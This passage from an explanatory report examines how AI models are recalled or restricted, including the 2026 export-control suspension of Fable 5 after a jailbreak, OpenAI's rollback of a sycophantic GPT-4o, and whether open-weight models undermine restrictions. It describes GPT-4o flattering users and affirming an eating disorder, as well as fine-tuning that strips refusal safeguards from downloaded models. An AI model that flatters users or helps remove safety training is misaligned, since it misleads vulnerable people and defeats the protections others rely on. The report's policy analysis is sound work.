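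Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone the same day. Its other models kept running. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this as the first time government intervention had suspended general access to a model.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some of the roughly 200 organisations that already had Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, could still use it after the order. Cisco, which makes network equipment, and Dragos, which protects industrial systems, kept their access, but ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost it. Constantin attributes the difference to the export rule, not to how deserving each organisation was.

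On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. The group included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer.

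### The dispute over whether it was justified

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The Trump administration feared that hostile actors could do the same. According to a Politico report that Bove cites, the administration had asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

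A government in that position can reasonably argue for acting first, because it cannot tell on the first day how far a new jailbreak extends, and attackers can use a public model while experts are still testing it. After the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

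Anthropic thought the order was a misunderstanding. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which security staff do every day. The company later tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled a model for every narrow jailbreak, no leading company could release a new one.

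Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which was losing sales while the models were off. But it named the models it had compared, so others could repeat the test. It also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined the safeguards from before and after the shutdown and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If weaker models could do the same work, the jailbreak added almost nothing to h, and the shutdown prevented very little harm. That is a good reason to think in hindsight that the order was a mistake, but weaker evidence that officials should have known this on June 12, before the testing.

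The order's terms also matched the risk poorly. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a French hospital lost access.

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also catches more harmless programming requests. After Anthropic switched Fable back on, some users complained that it had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions.

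Nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Jailbreaks would be scored on how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work an attacker needs to do, and how easily people can find them. Anthropic's tests suggest that the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. For the most severe cases, such as an attack that is already crippling a power grid, Anthropic promises to start countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

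### Restoring an older GPT-4o

OpenAI had an easier repair to make in April 2025, because it still had a version that worked. It had updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, flattering users, agreeing with their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. In one test described in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT's reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

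The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched the early feedback over the weekend and by Sunday knew something was wrong. Late that night they quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults across such a large service.

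OpenAI traced the behaviour to several changes that had each looked useful on their own. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People often like answers that agree with them, so this reward probably made the model more agreeable. Together, the changes weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. The automated test results were good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new version liked it, though that may have been because it flattered them. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block future launches, even when test results are good.

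About five days passed between the first release and the end of the rollback, and OpenAI took roughly three of those days to recognise the fault. A faster way to swap models would have saved a day at most.

### Copies of WizardLM-2

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers in Beijing published WizardLM-2, a family of open-weight language models, and took it down within hours. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* quotes them as saying they had "accidentally missed" a safety test that Microsoft requires before publication.

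By then several people had saved the files and reposted them on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. The company OctoAI had already started offering the model as a hosted service. It kept the model and ran its own toxicity test, which it described in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. So an outside company did the missing safety check after the developer could no longer act on the result.

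More than two years later, the model was still easy to find. Hugging Face hosted a user's copy on its *WizardLM-2-8x22B* page, and OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* page offered remote use for 62 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Ollama, a service for running models on one's own computer, listed 357,200 downloads of the model family on its *wizardlm2:8x22b-q2_K* page, though downloads are only a rough guide to how many people use it.

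The case is better evidence that releasing open weights is irreversible than that it is dangerous. Microsoft withdrew the model because its researchers had skipped a test, and nobody had shown that the model was more harmful than other open-weight models of the time.

### Recall rates for ordinary cars

Cars have a much longer record of recalls than AI models. In the United States, the manufacturer tells NHTSA about a safety defect and writes to the owners, who then have to book a free repair with a dealer. Manufacturers report progress for at least six quarters, so completion is usually measured at 18 months. By then, typically about two-thirds to three-quarters of the cars have had the repair. The rate is lower for old cars, partly because they have changed hands and the letters go to the wrong address.

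Some owners may not get a recalled car repaired even when the defect can kill. Air bags made by the Japanese company Takata could burst and spray metal fragments at a car's occupants. The recalls began in 2008 and grew to cover about 67 million air bags in the United States. In 2024, millions of them were still on the road.

A wireless update can repair a car without the owner having to respond to a letter or make an appointment. In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. The update added more prominent warnings and extra checks, and suspended drivers from using the system if they repeatedly failed to pay attention.

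In April 2024, NHTSA closed its long investigation of Autopilot and opened another into whether Tesla's recall update had worked. It had learned of 20 crashes involving cars that already had the new software, and its own early tests had raised concerns. Tesla told the agency that owners had to opt in to one part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. A recall can therefore count as complete for a car even if its driver has turned off some of the protection.

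### Waymo's recalls through November 2026

Waymo has fewer obstacles than Tesla because it owns every car it recalls. It has no owners or dealers to notify, and no driver can decline an update. Between December 2025 and November 2026, it reported at least five recalls of its driving software:

| Report dated | Fault | Vehicles | Response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 10, 2025 | Moving off again before a stopped school bus had finished loading or unloading | 3,067 | Software update, finished in November 2025 | More incidents, and a new federal inquiry |
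| May 6, 2026 | Slowing down but not stopping for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and in what weather the cars drove, from April 20 | Final repair still in development when Waymo filed the report |
| July 2, 2026 | Driving at speed into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Freeway restrictions, then software updates from June 16 to 29 | More cars in closed lanes that autumn |
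| November 19, 2026 | Entering and staying in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving | No repair as of November 30 |
| November 19, 2026 | Responding poorly to officers directing traffic at intersections | 4,488 | Software update, finished on November 6 | Repair complete before Waymo filed the report |

The response to flooding was the fastest. On April 20, an empty Waymo detected water across a road with a 40 mph speed limit and drove into it at reduced speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted the whole fleet the same day by changing its maps and weather rules. Four days later, it decided to call this a recall. The restrictions kept the cars off the roads where the fault mattered most, so engineers could work on a permanent repair in the meantime.

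The construction-zone recall also had a completion rate that ordinary car makers never reach. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that every car able to drive itself had the new software within two weeks. The update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones, slow down in them and give them priority over other freeway hazards.

The earlier software change did not solve the problem. Eight more incidents occurred in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo changed the software again on November 6 to keep its cars out of such lanes, but a few days later three more cars drove into lanes closed with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). By the end of the month, the company's only remedy was to keep its cars off the freeway.

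The school-bus recall followed a similar course. Waymo's cars would stop for a bus and then move off while its red lights were still flashing, when children might be crossing. Every affected car already had the updated software when Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). More incidents with school buses happened in Austin in January 2026, and they are being examined by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. In November NHTSA began reviewing whether the update had been adequate. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was finished, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

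A completion rate is therefore a poor measure of how well a software recall worked. In the invented example, a repair that reaches all 100,000 units but removes only half the fault leaves 50 incidents a month, while a perfect repair that reaches 70% of the units leaves 30. Waymo could reach nearly all its vehicles because it controlled them centrally, but the restrictions it applied while looking for a repair protected people better than some of the repairs did.

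A repair can also fail to cover a situation that engineers did not foresee. The recall about traffic officers followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

### Harm that a recall comes too late for

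The formula counts only the incidents that happen after somebody notices the fault. In the invented example, a fault that went unnoticed in a hosted model for three months would cause 300 incidents before its discovery and fewer than two afterwards. Cutting the shutdown time from 12 hours to one would prevent between one and two incidents, while finding the fault a month earlier would prevent 100. For a hosted system, better monitoring usually prevents many more incidents than a faster shutdown.

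A recall also can't undo harm or retrieve what a model has already produced. OpenAI could change ChatGPT's future answers, but it couldn't reverse what people had already done on the flattering advice. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, its customers kept the code it had written during its three days on sale. If any of that code had been a working exploit, an attacker could have gone on using it without the model.

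Physical products are slightly easier to recall than an AI system's answers. A clinic that learns a drug is contaminated can return its unused doses before they cause harm, but a developer that asks customers to return an answer cannot be sure they haven't kept a copy.

### The cost of losing the system

Switching a system off harms people who were using it safely. Suppose each of the 100,000 units in the example gives its user $10 of benefit a day. A shutdown would cost $30 million a month and prevent 100 incidents, or $300,000 per incident prevented. That is a low price for preventing a death but far too high for preventing a rude reply. If the fault affected only a twentieth of what people did with the system, blocking that part would cost $15,000 per incident prevented.

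Fable's customers lost access on a Friday evening without warning. They could switch to Opus 4.8 or another company's model, and few businesses could have come to depend on Fable in the three days it had been available. The same order a year after launch would have been much more disruptive. Organisations using Mythos to find security flaws in their own software had no other model available to them that was as good at it, so a shutdown meant some flaws would go undiscovered for longer.

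Some disruption continues after the system comes back, because customers now know that it can be withdrawn. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need a way to check the nationality of people who use AI. A business can also keep a second supplier ready or download an open-weight model, which its developer cannot recall. Frequent shutdowns of hosted models could therefore push cautious customers towards open-weight ones.

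### Legal power to order a recall

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, distinguishes withdrawal from recall. Withdrawal stops a system from reaching new customers. Recall applies to a system customers already have, and means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. Recall therefore covers a remote shutdown as well as the return of a physical product.

National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check whether products on sale meet EU rules, can investigate an AI system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the EU AI Act's rules, they can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a deadline they set, of at most 15 working days. The company responsible for a high-risk system must also act on its own as soon as it has reason to think the system breaks the rules.

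For general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT, the power belongs to the European Commission, which can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first open a formal discussion with the developer, who can offer binding commitments to reduce the risk. A developer that refuses the Commission's request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, a month after Fable returned.

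American law gives NHTSA a similar power over cars. It can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, but it must first show the manufacturer its evidence and let it respond. Most manufacturers issue a recall before NHTSA orders one. The June order to Anthropic instead relied on export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology from foreigners and involve no public finding that a product is defective. Anthropic said it supports a government power to block unsafe models but wants a statute to set out a fair and transparent process.

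None of these laws can restore control that a developer has already given up. If the Commission had ordered a recall of WizardLM-2, Microsoft could have deleted its own files, as it did without an order. The authorities could then have pursued, one at a time, the websites and hosting companies that offered copies in the EU, but would have had no practical way to find the copies on private computers.

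## Misuse: what restriction prevents when substitutes exist

An open-weight model that nobody can recall also weakens the restrictions on other models, because people whom one developer turns away can download it instead. How much harm a restriction prevents depends on three factors:

- r, the share of would-be misusers whom the developer refuses or catches.
- u, the share of those people who have no equally good substitute.
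- d, the extra harm each of them would have done with the model, compared with what they can do using their next best tool.

If N people a year want to misuse the model, the restriction prevents N × r × u × d of harm a year. Because the factors multiply, even perfect vetting prevents no harm if everyone it rejects has a substitute.

### Two illustrative cases

To take invented numbers, suppose 100 people a year want to misuse a model, and the developer refuses or catches 80 of them. Each could do $1 million more harm with the model than without it. In one case, almost none of the 80 has a substitute. In the other, anyone can download an equally capable open-weight model, and only eight of the 80 don't use it, because they don't know about it or can't set it up.

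| | No substitute | Open-weight equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| People refused or caught | 80 | 80 |
| Share without an equal substitute | 95% | 10% |
| Extra harm per person | $1 million | $1 million |
| **Harm prevented in a year** | **$76 million** | **$8 million** |

If the developer improved its vetting to stop 99 people instead of 80, it would prevent another $18 million of harm in the first case and less than $2 million in the second. The stricter checks would reject the same number of honest customers in both cases.

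A weaker substitute also matters, because it reduces d. If an open-weight model let each misuser cause $700,000 of the $1 million in harm, the restriction in the first case would prevent about $23 million instead of $76 million.

Multiplying averages can overstate the benefit, because the most dangerous people are often the best at getting past the checks. Suppose 90 of the 100 misusers are amateurs who would each do $100,000 of extra harm, and ten are professionals who would each do $9.1 million. The average is still $1 million. If the developer stops 85% of the amateurs but only 35% of the professionals, it still stops 80 people on average, but it prevents only about $38 million of harm in the first case, half the original figure. Professionals are also more likely to find a substitute, which would lower the figure further.

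Substitution can be much faster with software than with physical goods. The methamphetamine market took about 18 months to recover from the closure of two suppliers, while a customer refused access to one AI model can download another existing model the same day.

### The marginal-risk argument of 2024

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made the second and third factors central to the debate about open-weight models. It criticized many warnings for describing what a model could do but not what people could already do without it. A model that accurately describes a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if the same description is on Wikipedia.

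They proposed that anyone warning about open weights should take six steps: identify the threat and the attacker, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, give evidence that open models add to the risk, consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state the assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study might still be correct, but it was not enough to show that open models had increased the risk.

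In their own analysis, they reached opposite conclusions about two kinds of misuse. They found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had already fine-tuned open image models to depict particular victims, which was much easier than editing photographs by hand, and nobody could withdraw the models. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security holes. Attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models successfully this way. A company hosting a closed model would also have had trouble telling a criminal's search from a defender's.

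The cybersecurity conclusion depended on two stated assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Both have become harder to accept since 2024. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress, describes an October 2026 experiment with Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.3. Developers of the Firefox browser often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Because researchers ran the experiment, it is evidence of what criminals could do with the model, but little evidence of how many have tried.

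Measuring the marginal risk of each new open-weight model only against the best one already available can also make every release look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. Ten releases that each add 10% to the existing risk would raise it to about 2.6 times its original level. Kapoor and colleagues allowed for other baselines, including a hosted release of the same model, and a developer could also compare each release with what was available on a fixed date in the past.

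Supporters of open weights reply that defenders benefit too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic also quoted in the article, calls this claim overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. They disagree about how fast defenders can act, and Project Glasswing has since provided evidence on this.

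### The gap between closed and open-weight models

Restricting the strongest models protects people most while no open-weight model can do the same work. Several groups have estimated how long this period lasts by matching the best new open-weight model to an older closed model that performs about as well, then counting the months between their release dates.

AISI did this for cybersecurity in July 2026 with 70 tasks, ranging from those a technically trained beginner could solve to those that need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran models in a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far there as a closed model released nearly seven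 months before it. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it was easier to attack than a well-protected real one.

The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a similar gap using 291 tasks. Lyptus measured models by how long a human would take to do the tasks they could complete. Epoch AI has separate estimates for cybersecurity and for general ability, and it measures general ability by combining many benchmarks into one score.

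| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research, 2026 | Offensive cybersecurity | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The estimates use different tests, so the last two rows don't show that the gap has widened since July. By every estimate, open-weight models are months behind in cybersecurity, not years. AISI cautions that its results can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large improvements that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought in April 2026. It also says the results don't support conclusions about other fields, such as biology.

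A rival's closed model can also be a substitute. In April the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that OpenAI was reportedly about six months behind Anthropic in building a model as powerful as Mythos. Yet AISI counted both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, from the same month, among the largest advances in cyber ability it had seen. A rival's hosted model helps a misuser only if its safeguards are weaker or easier to get around, so the effectiveness of one company's restriction depends partly on how carefully the others control their models.

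### How long a restriction keeps its value

The price of a given ability also falls. AISI compared two pairs of models on the cost of tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. A 60% fall every four months would make the same work about 15 times cheaper after a year. In the other pair, the price fell much further, from $12.50 for Opus 4.5 to 28 cents for DeepSeek's V4-Pro five months later. Two pairs are too few to establish a reliable rate, and the figures are based on advertised prices, which may differ from the cost of the computing.

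Low prices make the substitute available to more people. An amateur can afford one long attempt at the simulated company network, which cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

In the two invented cases, the restriction prevents $76 million of harm a year while nobody has a substitute and $8 million a year once one exists. If an open-weight equivalent appears after six months, a two-year restriction prevents $38 million of harm in the first six months and $12 million in the remaining 18. By this rough estimate, each extra month before the equivalent appears increases the harm prevented by about $5.7 million.

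Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, so a lag of six to seven months would have ended in October or November. In June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other AI companies to have models of that class within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Restrictions on a leading cyber model therefore probably keep most of their value for six months to a year.

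The value of restriction then declines in stages. At first, most people would need rented computers to run an equivalent model, so a cloud provider could still cut off a customer whom investigators had identified. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year or less. Once an equivalent model can run on such a card, an attacker can use it at home without a provider. Restriction then protects only against people who lack the skill or persistence to switch, but it may be worth keeping if it burdens honest users little.

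### Safeguards on downloaded models

Developers could publish weights without giving misusers a good substitute if the safeguards stayed in place after the download, but most current safeguards do not. A downloaded model runs without the developer's filters and monitoring, so the main protection left is its training to refuse harmful requests. AISI says that anyone with the weights can often reverse this training easily. AISI did not need to do this with V4-Pro, which sometimes refused a task but usually complied after a few more attempts.

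*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to build stronger protection and finds that at most a few hundred steps of further training can consistently undo them. One likely reason is that refusal training changes how a model responds to a request but leaves most of its underlying knowledge intact, so further training only has to restore access to it.

A developer deciding whether to publish weights should therefore test what the model can do after an attacker has modified it. Testing only the published version would measure a safeguard that attackers may remove within a day of release.

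### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work. The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialised data and a computing budget of more than $1 million, but without the means to train an equally good model from scratch.

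The researchers first cut the model's refusal rate to nearly 0% without harming its general performance. For biology, they then trained it to answer specialist questions, find errors in laboratory instructions, and use a web browser better. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competitions. They did not release the altered models.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the others. It answered written questions very well but was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It also did worse than o3 in cybersecurity. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran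 separate biology tests and found the altered model about equal to o3 and roughly three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model had not reached the High threshold in either field. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss's scores from before the extra training. OpenAI took this as evidence that the release would add little risk, and published the weights.

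The comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because the researchers had altered their own model but not its competitors. Testing what a well-funded attacker could do also made the result more convincing than that of an ordinary refusal test. But the researchers had only the training methods and tools of 2025. People can apply later methods to the same weights, and OpenAI cannot undo the release if those methods work better. The comparison with other open-weight models also has the weakness of judging risk release by release, since gpt-oss became part of the baseline for the next developer.

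### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If training cannot reliably hide what a model knows, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford tested this on biology. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered versions of it.

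The filter first searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology. About 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. In one version, a small classifier checked the remaining documents in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back into the training data. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every document the word search had flagged. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training.

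The researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless topics, such as how scientists modify viruses, instead of testing real weapons knowledge. A model could score 46% on these four-option questions by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also rescored many questions without showing the options side by side.

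On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, though they matched the unfiltered model on general tests of knowledge and common sense. The researchers then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The filtering still limited what the models learned, and its protection lasted more than ten times as long as that of the best methods developers apply after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid one of those methods but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

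The protection had a large gap, because a filtered model could still find and use an answer in a document the researchers gave it. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics, closed this gap, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied documents. Someone who already has the right documents needs the model less, though it may still help them understand the documents faster.

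The models were also small, weak for their size and not trained to hold a conversation, so nobody can tell from them whether a much more capable model could work out the missing facts from the rest of biology. The attack that the filtered models resisted took only about 17 hours on two chips, and a determined attacker could train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think that good data would be harder to get than computing power. The set of harmless questions and documents they used had cost its makers more than $200,000, and a dangerous set would need rarer expertise.

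OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that light filtering achieves little. The company roughly halved the training data from several biology sources, but the model's biology scores were about what its general ability would predict.

Filtering looks less promising for cybersecurity. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general programming and reasoning ability, and a developer cannot remove programming from the training data without making the model useless for most customers. Filtering could still help with hosted biology models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could train a model without the dangerous knowledge, then connect it to a specialist database for trusted users only.

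### Theft, shared accounts and distillation

A restricted model can also supply its own substitute if it leaks. The three main routes affect different parts of the calculation.

An outsider with a shared or stolen account can use the model until the host notices, which lowers r, the share of misusers the developer stops. The risk grows with the number of customers. If each approved organisation had a one in 1,000 chance of losing an account each month, the monthly chance of at least one loss would be about 5% with 50 organisations and 18% with 200. By April 29, three weeks after the launch of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had not named the outside vendor involved in a reported case of unauthorised access to the model or explained how it happened, according to SingerLewak's *Anthropic’s Mythos Preview* (2026).

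Stealing the weights does more lasting damage, because the developer cannot cut off the thief's access. If the thief publishes the weights, u falls towards zero for everyone at once. The loss is greatest in the first months, because a year later the stolen model may be no better than one anyone can download.

Distillation, or training a rival model on another model's answers, often produces a weaker imitation, so it may reduce d more than it reduces u. It could also shorten the gap between closed and open-weight models, so defences against it are part of the case for restriction. Keeping a model from the public removes the easiest source of answers to copy, but a developer that also sells a closely related public model, as Anthropic does, must protect that model too.

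### Project Glasswing and the head start

Anthropic justified its restriction on Mythos Preview as temporary. The model could find and exploit security flaws better than almost any human, and the company expected others to build similar models soon. Anthropic therefore gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had equally good tools. The initiative, Project Glasswing, started with Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large companies, plus more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

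Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, objected within days that the real risks might already be out there. Anthropic accepted that many public models could find large numbers of flaws. Results from Mozilla, which makes Firefox, give some idea of how much more Mythos Preview can find. While testing it, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. But an attacker needs only one good flaw, so the number a defender finds may not reflect the difference in misuse risk.

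By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to its progress report of that date. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, including power, water and health-care providers, bringing the total to about 200. By October the project had found more than 129,000 verified flaws, according to *Anthropic、Cyber Verification Programを拡張* (三村, 2026).

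The complete restriction lasted nine weeks, until Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, as Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported. After that, the head start depended on Fable blocking risky requests. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said the safeguards on its public models blocked most cyber work, and the company moved Glasswing's members into the highest tier of its vetting programme.

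Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the repair. In May, Anthropic saw that these steps had become the slow part. It had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, many of them volunteers, and they had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. The number of patches was low partly because Anthropic's project was young, and the company expected many more soon.

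The public record had not improved much by November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Garrity used Anthropic's dashboard, which covers the company's scans of open-source software but not its partners' code.

| Open-source flaws on November 2, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
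| Found by the models, mostly unreviewed | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Confirmed as real and distinct | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers, with no fix recorded | 4,866 |
| Recorded as fixed | 217 |

Only 4% of the confirmed flaws had a recorded fix. Since September the ledger had gained 4,613 findings and 15 fixes. At that rate, maintainers would need more than 50 years to clear the reports they already had. Such a slow rate suggests that the ledger misses many repairs, and Anthropic had said in May that maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it. But the rate would also be slow if overworked volunteers had fallen far behind.

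Some reports also waste the maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities. His experience with one project may not be typical, but Garrity also found 1,654 duplicates in the ledger and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn.

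Companies that own their code have done better because they can order their own engineers to repair it, as Mozilla did. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. This is evidence that defenders can use AI to repair code quickly when they control the code, and that they did not always need the restricted model.

On October 8 Anthropic (2026) wrote of Glasswing that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". By then the restriction had lasted about six months, roughly as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Anthropic had announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in August, and it now added a free scanning service for open-source projects and a programme for the companies that protect power grids, water systems and transport. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out program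 for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that the company had offered models and technical help to more than half of the US states. Anthropic conceded that AI cannot fix many of the things that make critical infrastructure hard to defend.

The case for Glasswing is strongest for software whose owners could repair it within those six months. Because Anthropic did not release the model to everyone in April, attackers had less time with equally good tools before Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws. Nobody has measured how many attacks this prevented, because that would require knowing what would have happened under an open release. For the open-source flaws that remain unrepaired, the main result of the head start so far is a list of what needs fixing.

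Even when developers fix a flaw quickly, attackers can learn from the published fix before users install it, as the Firefox experiment showed. Defenders therefore need enough of a head start to both write the fix and install it. That may take days for a browser that updates itself, but a water company that has to shut down equipment to change its software may need much longer than the six months it got.

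## What restriction costs and who decides

Anthropic chose which organisations got a head start from Project Glasswing. No law specified whom it had to admit, and an organisation it left out could only ask Anthropic again. Critics of restricted distribution say it gives a few developers too much power, and that a company selling AI services is a poor judge of who should have them.

### Shevlane's answer to the objection

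Shevlane raised this objection to his own proposal and gave two replies. The first is that developers do not have to decide alone. Governments could set rules about which abilities an AI developer offers to whom, just as they ban shops from selling alcohol to children. They could also require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access. Civil society bodies could set these standards instead, or a central organisation could host models from many developers and decide who may use each one.

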